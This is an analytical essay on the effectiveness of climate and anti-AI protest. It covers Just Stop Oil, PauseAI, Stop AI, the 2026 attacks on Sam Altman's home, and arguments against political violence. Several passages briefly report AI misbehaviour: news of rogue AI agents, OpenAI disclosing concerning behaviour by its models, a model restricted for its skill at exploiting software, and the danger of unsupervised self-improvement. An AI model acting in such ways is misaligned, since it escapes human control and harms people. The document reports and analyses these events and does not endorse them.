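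People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more willing to donate to Friends of the Earth, sign its petitions or attend its events. There was also weak evidence of polarisation, as people who were already cool towards the moderates became slightly less supportive of climate policy. An earlier survey, taken after the group's protests at oil depots in April 2022, had found some increase in willingness to act. Disrupting the industry may work better than disrupting commuters, but two surveys of different protests are not enough to establish this.

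The climbers attacked nobody and did not set out to destroy anything, though a police motorcyclist was injured in the traffic disruption they caused. The survey is therefore evidence about disruptive nonviolent action and does not support Malm's case for property destruction. It also does not show whether the protest was right. One reader objected that trapping people in their cars was immoral whatever the polls showed, and another agreed but still wanted to know whether it worked.

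Blockades may also hurt a movement. Street blockades reduced support for Germany's climate movement, according to a German poll cited in the Carnegie study. Last Generation, the group behind many of those blockades, has since renamed itself New Generation.

### What Just Stop Oil won

On 27 March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced the end of its street campaign and said it had won its demand. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised to issue no new licences.

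Just Stop Oil's clearest success was getting attention. In April 2023 newspapers mentioned it more often than Extinction Rebellion (XR), although XR's march that month was at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. But Berglund and colleagues found that only about 14% of articles about Just Stop Oil mentioned oil and gas licences. In July 2023 they asked 250 people what the group wanted. Most had heard of it, but only 17 could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

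Coverage of licences increased from 106 articles in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, and it tended to rise and fall with coverage of the group. The protests probably helped, but politicians also contributed. The Conservative government was preparing to issue new licences that summer, and a minister called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", which put both subjects in the same articles.

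Public support is harder to credit to the group. Only 16% of people viewed it favourably. In May 2023, more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it. By July more people opposed it, but by February 2025 opinion had returned to roughly where it started. Conservative voters accounted for most of the shift, and Berglund and colleagues think they were responding to their party's arguments about energy security. Concern about climate change barely changed. The protests therefore neither won over the public nor caused the lasting backlash that critics had predicted.

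Labour's policy matched the demand, but nobody can say whether Labour would have adopted it anyway. The party's leader, Keir Starmer, had called the group "pathetic", but the group may still have influenced the policy, since a party can accept a demand while attacking the people who make it. Environmental organisations had also campaigned lawfully against new drilling for years.

A ban on new licences also leaves existing ones in place. In September 2023 the previous government approved Rosebank, a North Sea field containing about 500 million barrels of oil and gas, under a licence that companies already held. Greenpeace and another group held up Rosebank with a lawsuit, in which a Scottish court ruled the approval unlawful in January 2025. New fields take years to start producing, so the licence ban cannot yet have reduced emissions much. Other countries may also replace some of the oil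 that Britain leaves in the ground.

### New laws and longer sentences

Parliament made protest riskier while these campaigns were under way. A 2022 law set a maximum sentence of ten years for causing a public nuisance, and a 2023 law created new offences such as interfering with major roads and other key infrastructure. Ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify the crackdown, but the government had introduced the first bill in March 2021, before Insulate Britain or Just Stop Oil existed.

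In July 2024 a judge sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists, including Hallam, to four to five years in prison for planning the motorway protest that Social Change Lab had studied. An appeal court shortened the sentences. Another court later convicted two of the climbers and set their sentencing for May 2026, three and a half years after the protest, according to UKNIP's *Just Stop Oil Duo Guilty for M25 Gantry Stunt*.

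A report co-published by researchers at Queen Mary University of London and Defend Our Juries, which campaigns on behalf of protesters, counted 286 cases of imprisonment among climate and pro-Palestinian protesters since 2019. Montague (2026), in *Prison 'used more' for climate, genocide activists*, writes that the 256 cases with reliable records added up to 136 years, an average of about six months. The total doesn't separate the two movements.

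The public's view of these punishments depends on who receives them. In 2023 only 29% of people favoured prison for nonviolent but disruptive protest such as blocking a road, but in a 2024 poll a majority approved of the sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists. The group's unpopularity may have made harsh treatment easier to defend, even though it did not turn people against climate policy. The group ended its street campaign eight months after the longest sentences. Repression may have hastened that decision, but the group also claimed victory, which could explain why it stopped.

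The government has gone further against Palestine Action, a group outside the climate movement that damages arms factories. It banned the group as a terrorist organisation in July 2025, and the Court of Appeal upheld the ban in June 2026. The Straits Times' *British court upholds terrorism ban on activist group Palestine Action* quotes the judge, Sue Carr, as contrasting Palestine Action's secret cells with suffragettes who operated "transparently in the open". That contrast is overstated, because suffragette arsonists often worked in secret too. A climate group that took up Malm's proposal in Britain could now face a similar ban, which would make supporting the group a crime even for people who have damaged nothing.

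Courts have punished minor damage by climate activists unevenly. In September 2024 a judge jailed the two Just Stop Oil supporters who had thrown soup at *Sunflowers*, one for two years and the other for 20 months, although they had damaged only the frame. Just Stop Oil (2026) reported that two other supporters, who had painted Oxford's Radcliffe Camera orange in 2023, received suspended sentences in September 2026, eighteen months after the group announced the end of its protests.

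## The movement against advanced AI since 2023

The movement against advanced AI has taken people and tactics from the climate movement, but it is much smaller. Its biggest marches have drawn hundreds of people, while the biggest climate marches have drawn millions. Some supporters think AI could wipe out humanity, while others object to losing their jobs or to data centres, the huge buildings that house the computers AI runs on. This difference matters for understanding the violence of 2026, because only some of it appeared to be connected to fear of extinction.

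### PauseAI and Stop AI

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Campaigners founded PauseAI that year to press for a pause. PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law, so the group relies on marches, lobbying and letters.

In August 2025 its British branch published a letter in which more than 60 politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not let the British government's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A few months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but Google may have planned to do so anyway.

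Farahn Morgan reports in *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) that Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and founded Stop AI because they wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow. Stop AI demands a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most mental tasks, and on any more powerful AI. On its website, the group argues, much as Extinction Rebellion did, that history shows nonviolent movements can win quickly once enough people join.

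Stop AI's members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. In February 2025 police arrested three people who allegedly refused to leave OpenAI's property in San Francisco, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Like the Europeans who destroyed genetically modified crops, the group hoped to use a trial to publicize its cause. In November 2025 an investigator for its public defender walked on stage at an event to serve OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena, which got the group into the national news.

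### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 after internal disputes. On 1 September he began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His statement, *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, argued that AI was already doing serious harm and that the race to build more powerful systems threatened life on Earth. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started another strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) counted three strikers in all.

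Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, and Trazzi had stopped before him. Several news outlets covered the strikes, which was a lot of publicity for so few people, but neither company responded.

### The lockdown at OpenAI

By the autumn of 2025 Stop AI had a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. He wanted to talk less about extinction because frightened people tend to shut down, but Kirchner disagreed. According to Morgan, Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting in November, came back to ask for access to the group's money, and hit Yakko several times in the head when the group refused. Yakko says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner apologised, but the group expelled him.

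Kirchner then disappeared and missed a court date. A member of Stop AI warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its offices. Members said they knew of no specific threat. No attack followed, and he was still missing in February 2026. Friends described him as very stressed and consumed by fear that AI would hurt his sister.

Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned what Kirchner had done. Stop AI also changed how it worked. It held a vigil at City Hall where members prayed for the safety of AI company employees, and it took advice from Extinction Rebellion members on looking after its own activists. One of its advisers publicly asked people to stop predicting that AI might kill everyone by 2027.

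### A broader coalition

In late February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with a new group, Pull the Plug. Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, had started Pull the Plug a few months earlier. The group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should be developed. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates the peak crowd at about 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest in London the previous summer had attracted a few dozen people.

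The coalition explains much of this growth, since each group supplied about half of the marchers. Many came to protest water use, stolen artwork or the power of technology companies. One musician suggested licensing AI for worthwhile uses instead of banning it. A broad coalition can draw a bigger crowd, but the crowd's size is then a poor measure of support for a pause.

The American protests had a similar mix. In March 2026 Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, led nearly 200 people past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The group asks the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others do. On 11 July about 400 people joined another of its marches, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). The marchers' complaints included job cuts and rising rents as well as extinction. Hunter Glenn, a copywriter who lost his job soon after his employer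 adopted AI tools, told the Los Angeles Times he was more worried about the threat to civilisation (*They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*, 2026).

### The attacks of 2026

Between those two San Francisco marches, three incidents in about a week made violence the main story about the movement. A fourth incident, vandalism in Montreal, followed in September.

| Date | Target | Harm | Evidence of motive | Reported legal position |
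| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early April | Home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman | 13 bullets hit the house | A note reading "No Data Centers" | Attacker not publicly identified that month |
| 10 April | Altman's home in San Francisco | Fire at a gate, no injuries | A document warning of human extinction | One man charged, plea of not guilty |
| 12 April | The street outside Altman's home | No injuries | None given | Two people arrested on suspicion of negligently firing a gun |
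| 15 September | Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal | Broken windows and graffiti | The slogan "burn the data centers" | One woman arrested, then released |

Gibson had supported a data centre that won approval in his district. The Week's *AI*, a round-up of press comment, presents the shooting at his home and both incidents at Altman's as a single violent backlash, but only the first incident at Altman's home, on 10 April, has a documented link to fears of extinction. The note in the Gibson case suggests a local dispute over a building. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports no motive for the second incident at Altman's home, where the suspected offence was negligence.

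Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour after that attack. Prosecutors allege that he set the fire intending to kill Altman and a security guard, then threatened to burn down the headquarters and kill the people inside. They say he was carrying a document that described AI as a cause of "our impending extinction" and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. As of May, officials had not said whether Altman was at home during the attack.

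Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson. The state charges carry sentences from 19 years to life, and he also faces federal charges, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer called the incident a "property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, an alternative to ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

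The two sides disagree about what he intended, and a plea does not settle the question. Psychosis and a sincere fear of extinction could both have played a part, so even a conviction might not show how much the movement's ideas contributed.

Global News reports in *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal* that about ten people are suspected of the damage at Mila. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, adds that vandals damaged a nearby building belonging to an AI company. "Ransack" overstates what happened, since the police described smashed windows and painted walls and did not say that anyone had gone inside. This was property destruction, with no reported injuries.

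The vandalism happened hours before an AI conference that Mila had helped organise, which may explain the choice of target. Mila would be a strange target for people worried about extinction, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known scientists warning of it.

### Disavowals and blame

AI safety groups condemned the attack on Altman's home within days. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous technology, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. A prominent writer on AI risk repeated in *AI #164*, in the newsletter thezvi, that political violence is never acceptable. But some people on social media cheered and called the attacker a hero.

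Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports PauseAI's statement that none explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous. Moreno-Gama had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after being told it would. Its rule kept such talk off the forum but did not help the group predict what he would do after he left.

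Stop AI also distanced itself from its founders in its statement, saying it had removed them the previous year after "provocative statements regarding violence". Morgan, however, reports that Reichstadter left over internal disputes and that the group expelled Kirchner after the alleged assault.

Officials and companies responded less uniformly. The federal prosecutor promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism. Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, went further, saying that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences.

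Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher, publicly objected that it was wrong to lump all critics together or suggest they should keep their concerns to themselves. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Wolfe softened this objection after reading Lehane's full remarks. The attack gave OpenAI an occasion to criticise peaceful opponents, but not all of its staff accepted the argument.

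The attack's effect on company security is harder to determine, because OpenAI had locked down its offices five months earlier and had long advised employees to remove their badges before going outside.

### Turnout, sign-ups and opinion

The turnout figures do not show that protests shrank after the April attacks, although the figures come from different organisers and reporters. A drop would be expected if the attacks had badly frightened supporters.

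| Date | Protest | Approximate turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI, London | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | 300 |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Nearly 200 |
| April 2026 | *Attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco* | |
| July 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | 400 |
| 17 September 2026 | March on OpenAI and Anthropic, San Francisco | Dozens |
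| 19 November 2026 | Rally at Anthropic, San Francisco | More than 100 |

The fairest comparison is between the March and July marches, because the same group held both in the same city. Turnout doubled, but by July technology companies were laying off thousands of people, which gave many of the marchers a personal reason to come. The fall in turnout in September may not mean much either, because that march was on a Thursday and the July one was on a Saturday.

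Events unrelated to protest also brought people in. PauseAI's sign-ups surged after news in August and September 2026 about rogue AI agents and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who thought the industry was neglecting safety. The march of 17 September likewise followed OpenAI's disclosure of six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). A movement that grows when AI itself alarms people will probably grow after almost any tactic, so organisers could easily give their tactics too much credit.

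The Week reported in April that only 26% of Americans saw AI as a positive force, but one figure isn't enough to tell whether the attacks changed anyone's mind. The attacks also had no obvious effect on legislation, and protesters in September were still asking for an international treaty and enforceable safety standards.

Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that radical outbursts can make moderates more credible, and that the movement as a whole was gaining leverage. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, feared that the attacks would make a peaceful movement look bad. Both were predicting the effect of an attack that had happened only days earlier.

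No study appears to have isolated the effect of these attacks, and it would be difficult to do now. The three April incidents came within about a week, and that month Anthropic also restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected cybersecurity firms because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. Anyone who became more worried about AI that month could have been reacting to the model, the attacks or both. A before-and-after survey like Social Change Lab's on the M25 protest would have helped, but researchers could not have planned one around a surprise attack.

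### The protests at Anthropic in November 2026

More than 100 people rallied outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Coxon spoke, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, Anthropic said in its own prospectus that it would be unsafe to let AI systems design the next generation unsupervised. The company and the protesters therefore agreed about part of the danger but disagreed about whether to stop.

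At noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested four of them at the request of the building's owner and issued citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Reichstadter spoke through a megaphone at the blockade. The lawful rally and the blockade took place hours apart on the same pavement, so any coverage or pressure that followed is attributable to both.

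Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike there. He wanted Anthropic to stop developing AI, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and put a notice on its products headed "AI might kill everyone". A second person joined on the second day, and Anthropic did not immediately comment (Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*). Callender said that going without food for 40 days or more would be bad press for the company, and he planned to move on to OpenAI afterwards (Tom's Hardware, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). On 2 December he was on his tenth day (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*).

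These are large demands for one or two people to make of a company valued at $1.7 trillion. A smaller request, such as a public meeting with Anthropic's leadership, would have made it easier to tell whether a hunger strike can influence the company at all.

### Local opposition to data centres

Opponents of data centres have achieved far more. By April 2026 Americans had stopped or delayed $64 billion worth of projects in two years, according to The Week. Voters in Festus, Missouri, had removed local politicians who approved a data centre, and Maine was considering a statewide ban. In September Wilkins put the investment threatened by local opposition at about $130 billion. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show how much opposition grew over the summer. The $64 billion also includes projects that may only open late.

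Residents applied most of this pressure through councils and elections, though police also arrested scores of people who protested at or disrupted local meetings. The residents had an advantage over PauseAI because a data centre needs permission from officials whom a few thousand neighbours can vote out, whereas no local council can order OpenAI to stop training a model. The campaigns were already winning before anyone shot at Gibson's house, so the shooting cannot explain their earlier success.

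Residents mostly objected to water use and electricity bills, and a company that loses a data centre site in one county can build in another. The residents would then have got what they wanted, but the computers would still be training AI elsewhere.

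## How far the historical comparisons carry over to climate and AI

A county council can refuse a data centre, but limiting climate change or dangerous AI would take agreement among rival companies and governments. Past movements are most useful as guides where they faced similar obstacles. The table compares past movements with the climate and AI movements on seven features that affect how a campaign can win.

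| Feature | Climate | Closest past movements | Advanced AI | Closest past movements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reform or overthrow | Reform | Suffrage, civil rights | Reform | Suffrage, civil rights |
| Who decides | Nearly 200 governments and countless companies and households | None | A few leading companies and their governments, with others close behind | Nuclear weapons |
| Local or global | Global problem with many local sites | Nuclear power, for the sites | Global problem with data centres that companies can build elsewhere | Genetically modified (GM) crops |
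| Visible or forecast harm | Visible already, with worse forecast | The test ban, because scientists could measure fallout | Job losses are visible, but extinction is a forecast | The Nuclear Freeze |
| Commercial value | Very high, but cleaner substitutes exist | The ozone campaign | Very high, with no close substitute | The abolition of slavery |
| Time available | Decades, though delay adds to the harm | Suffrage | Unknown, perhaps only years | The test ban, which took six years |
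| Reversibility | Warming lasts for centuries, but every tonne avoided helps | Protection of ancient forests | Perhaps none once people lose control | Nuclear weapons |

AI has most in common with nuclear weapons, which account for four of its seven historical matches. The biggest difference is that governments owned the warheads and earned nothing from them, whereas private companies build AI and make money from each improvement. Climate shares one or two features with each of many movements but has no close parallel among them.

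Counting the similarities between a past movement and a current one can mislead, because one difference may outweigh several similarities. For example, British suffragists lost a vote in 1912 and won six years later, but a movement trying to prevent human extinction may not get a second attempt.

### How the reference class changes the answer

An organiser estimating the chance that a large peaceful campaign will win a ban on more powerful AI could start from the success rate of nonviolent uprisings since 2010, which is about 34%. Gamson's rate for American groups that neither used nor suffered violence is higher, at 53%, but he counted partial gains as success. The campaigns against nuclear weapons suggest that protesters could influence which proposals governments discuss without getting most of what they ask for.

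The advice on tactics changes too. A movement for a national AI law would need to win over distant voters, as civil rights campaigners did. Delays helped defeat nuclear power stations and could also work against a pipeline or a data centre, but an AI company can sell its current models while it builds new ones. Shoppers hardly missed GM ingredients, but people who use AI every day would notice if it were gone.

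In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the fact that abolitionists quickly changed the public's mind about slavery, even though it was deeply embedded in the economy and very costly to end. Slavery is a better match for AI's commercial value than GM crops are. But Parliament banned the slave trade only in 1807, twenty years after campaigners formed their main committee, and abolishing slavery itself took about three more decades, which is too slow for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

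### What stopping one company would achieve

Many protests target a single AI company, but rivals limit what such a protest can achieve. Suppose company A will build a dangerously powerful system in 24 months, and company B is g months behind. If A stops and nothing else changes, B will build the system in 24 + g months, so the world gains g months. If t(1), t(2) and so on are the dates on which successive developers would build it, stopping the first k of them gains:

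delay = t(k+1) − t(1)

For example, if company A leads and its rivals are 3, 6 and 12 months behind, stopping A gains 3 months, and stopping the top three companies gains 12. A rule that binds everyone gains as much time as it lasts.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open models, whose weights can be downloaded, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. If every company with closed models stopped developing them and the makers of open models continued, this might delay AI progress by only about four months.

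The estimate is rough, because the delay would be shorter if A's researchers and chips went to its rivals, and longer if the rivals depended on copying A or felt less pressure to hurry once A had stopped. Comparisons of released models also omit whatever companies haven't released. Still, any of these corrections would have to be very large to turn a few months into a decade.

A delay of a few months could be valuable if governments were about to agree on a treaty, but a tactic that stops one company could also make a treaty less likely. If the tactic gains four months but lowers the chance of a binding ten-year rule by more than about 3.3 percentage points (4 months ÷ 120 months), it loses more time on average than it gains.

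Partial success is useful in limiting climate change. Closing one coal-fired power station usually reduces emissions even if the others stay open, though some of the coal may be burned elsewhere. Stopping a single AI site or company, however, would not remove the danger from AI. Campaigns against local sites therefore make more sense for climate activists than for people who fear extinction from AI, and Lemóniz is a weaker precedent for AI as a result.

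One way around the problem is a conditional promise, like the one Stop the AI Race wants from company heads. Such a promise requires little of a company until its rivals make it too, and it could help governments write a rule that binds all the companies.

### Yudkowsky's argument for law

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning to argue against violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote in April 2026 after the attack on Altman's home. He believes that an AI far more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone, wherever it was built, so a ban would have to work in every country. Removing one executive, researcher or company would not achieve such a ban, because boards replace executives, researchers change jobs, and the chip maker Nvidia would sell its chips to someone else. He wants a treaty to gather specialised AI chips in a limited number of internationally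 supervised data centres.

Yudkowsky accepts that such a treaty would depend on force, and that states might eventually have to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. He distinguishes this from private violence because people can learn what a law forbids and stay safe by obeying it. They can't protect themselves that way from an unknown number of private attackers, so private attacks frighten people and reduce support for the movement.

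He also says statistics show that movements with nonviolent doctrines achieve their goals more often, especially in states with functioning police. The best-known worldwide figures, which mostly describe uprisings, support this only weakly, but his main argument doesn't depend on them. Even if violence had helped most past movements, stopping one AI company would still gain only a few months.

Several commenters challenged the statistics. One noted that former members of the Weathermen, a group that bombed American government buildings in the 1970s, later obtained desirable university posts. Another replied that the members' later careers don't show whether the bombings advanced their aims. The first commenter also argued that successful revolutionaries hide or justify their violence afterwards, which makes violence look less effective than it is. But the commenter's own examples, the American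 and Russian revolutions, are famous for their violence. Both are still poor guides to AI because they were attempts to replace a government.

Another complaint was that researchers don't want to publish evidence that violent protest works. Some such evidence has been published, including Gould and Klor's study of Palestinian attacks and a study linking the 1992 Los Angeles riots to support for school spending, though journals may still favour the opposite result. The commenter who had reviewed the research on protests gave an 80% probability that violent protest doesn't work, but only 40% that it backfires. These estimates are consistent with the experiments on public opinion.

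Another commenter denied that legitimate force has to come from the state. The commenter argued that Parliament could justify fighting Charles I in the English Civil War because it was defending rules the king had broken. On this view, people with no other recourse may act in self-defence, even against people who merely seem to be trying to kill everyone. But opponents of AI in democracies do have other recourse, since they can vote, sue, lobby and strike, and residents have already stopped data centres through local councils. Acting against people who merely seem to be a threat is also a dangerously low standard when the threat is a forecast that many experts dispute.

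Yudkowsky's main precedent for an AI treaty is the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Many people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought that only a world dictatorship could keep every country from building them. But one commenter objected that governments cooperated only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. The nonproliferation treaty slowed the spread but did not stop it, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. This makes it a worrying precedent, because in Yudkowsky's view a single failure to contain superhuman AI could be fatal.

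### Whether extreme stakes justify violence

Some people argue that anyone who really expected extinction would use violence to prevent it. Most of them oppose AI regulation and want to show that people who warn of extinction are either dangerous or insincere. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the newsletter writer Zvi collects many examples of this argument from the days after the attack on Altman's home. In one, a critic says that people who believe in the danger but refuse to use violence are cowards.

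The argument that extinction risk could justify an attack depends on multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, which could seem to outweigh the harm of an attack. But an attack that raised the chance by the same amount, for example by making a treaty harder to reach, would cause 8,000 deaths on average. High stakes make it more important to know whether an attack would raise or lower the risk, but they provide no evidence about which it would do.

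Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on AI extinction with Yudkowsky, argues that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which does nothing for the child however certain the parent is of the diagnosis. One commenter found this analogy unfair, because an attacker at least has a theory of how the victim contributes to the danger. The objection is reasonable, but the theory is still a bad one if it ignores that someone else would take the victim's place.

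Zvi replies first that political violence is immoral and would be immoral even if it worked. Critics sometimes treat the claim that violence is ineffective as an admission that the speaker would use it if it were effective. Zvi answers that people stress the ineffectiveness of violence because it is less obvious than the immorality, which nearly everyone already accepts.

Each reply covers a weakness in the other. The argument that violence is ineffective depends on the facts of each case, so somebody will always claim to have found an exception. The argument from principle avoids this problem, but it won't move a person who thinks only consequences matter. Even that person has reason to want a firm rule, because people who feel desperate are poor judges of whether their own case is the exception.

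People on either side of the AI debate can also use extreme stakes to justify violence. Zvi reports that some supporters of faster AI development have threatened its opponents, reasoning that AI will cure diseases, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. If a sincere belief that the stakes are enormous were enough to justify violence, each side could justify attacking the other.

### Technologies that countries gave up

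Yudkowsky's treaty would require governments to forgo a valuable technology. In *The Coming Wave*, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman argues that technologies as broadly useful as electricity almost always spread. Charlie Harrison replied in 2023 that electricity is the wrong reference class, because individual inventors developed it and no organised movement tried to stop them for fear of catastrophe. Harrison instead looked for technologies that countries restrained after protests, despite powerful commercial or strategic backers.

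Harrison estimated how many percentage points protests added to the probability of each decision. CFCs are chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

| Decision | Estimated effect of protest | An important difference from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 | Britain set targets without banning the product |
| Halt to a Harvard geoengineering test, 2021 | 30–60 | A university ran the project |
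| Europe's halt on new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 | Europe could import GM feed |
| Reagan's turn towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 | Governments owned the weapons |
| Nuclear arms treaties that followed | 5–15 | Two governments could agree on most of the cuts |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–23 | 10–30 | Other power sources were available |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 | Manufacturers could switch to substitutes |
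| Stricter world rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 | A leading producer could profit from substitutes |
| Kazakhstan's nuclear disarmament, early 1990s | 5–15 | The United States helped pay for it |
| Sweden's decision against nuclear weapons, 1960s | 1–15 | The weapons offered little protection |

The geoengineering case shows how quickly a small campaign can work when the target has little to lose. Researchers planned a balloon test in northern Sweden, without releasing any particles, as a step towards studying how to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous Saami people, objected in a public letter. About a month later, the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Protesters in Kazakhstan faced a much stronger opponent, the Soviet military, but still forced it to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear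 tests planned for 1989.

These figures are personal judgements based on a few hours' research into each case. Harrison chose technologies that countries had restrained, so the figures can't show how often protests fail. Still, for both arms control and CFCs, Harrison gives protest much less credit for the international agreement than for the national decision. If that is right, the cases are least encouraging about international agreements, which are the kind of rule AI would need.

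One reader objected that none of these movements faced companies willing to spend perhaps tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The reader argued that governments see AI as they once saw railways and would restrict it only if scientists clearly agreed on the danger. Harrison answered that profits had been large in other cases too. A 2010 law extending the lives of German reactors was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit, but the government reversed the extension after the Fukushima disaster the following year.

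The objection has become stronger since then. When Harrison wrote, investors valued Anthropic at roughly $5 billion, and Harrison estimated the combined value of the major oil companies at around $1 trillion. Anthropic alone is now worth more than $1 trillion. In August 2025, according to Transformer, backers of the AI industry launched a network of American political committees with more than $100 million to support friendly candidates.

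In *Go Mobilize*, a companion study of the protests against GM crops, Harrison asked whether similar protests could bring about an American pause in AI development. Harrison doubted that they could in the short term, because a pause had few powerful political allies, but thought they could more plausibly raise public awareness.

### The dispute over a mass movement

If a binding rule needs political allies, campaigners must choose between seeking them privately and building public pressure. In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) make Social Change Lab's case for public pressure. They describe most AI safety advocacy as slow, expert-led and cut off from the public. They think social movements may suit AI because it develops quickly, unpredictably and in many areas of life at once. Movements could also push companies and politicians to be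 as cautious as the public wants.

Private advocacy has produced fragile gains. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to disclose information about their models, but President Trump rescinded it. A movement might have made the order politically harder to rescind, though broad public support for the Roadless Rule did not stop the Trump administration from moving to rescind it.

Social Change Lab thinks a movement needs shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, money and networks, and a political opening. In *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025), the group found the AI safety movement weak on most of these. People enjoyed using chatbots, the dangers felt abstract, and no disaster had yet united people with separate complaints. Some of this changed in 2026, when alarming news brought PauseAI many new recruits. But the movement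 still has no shared goal. Cathy Rogers told Transformer that climate groups can disagree about tactics because they all want to limit warming, whereas AI's critics range from screenwriters to people who fear extinction.

Visible harms may be the easiest way to recruit people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about existential risk will not build the movement that AI safety needs. But people who join to protect their jobs or water supply may not support the policies that would prevent extinction.

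In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues against a mass movement largely because he thinks a popular campaign would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality and technology companies, and that those concerns would eventually take it over. Opposition to data centres fits this prediction, since it has attracted far more people than PauseAI while pursuing different aims.

Leicht also thinks AI policy changes too quickly for a movement to keep up. Supporters commit to a specific demand and may see any change to it as betrayal. A campaign to stop AI development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would already be out of date. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

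The Nuclear Freeze suggests that a movement can be effective despite this problem. Its one simple demand hastened arms talks, and officials worked out the details. The test ban is better evidence for Leicht's view, because many activists stopped campaigning after winning a treaty that did not end the arms race.

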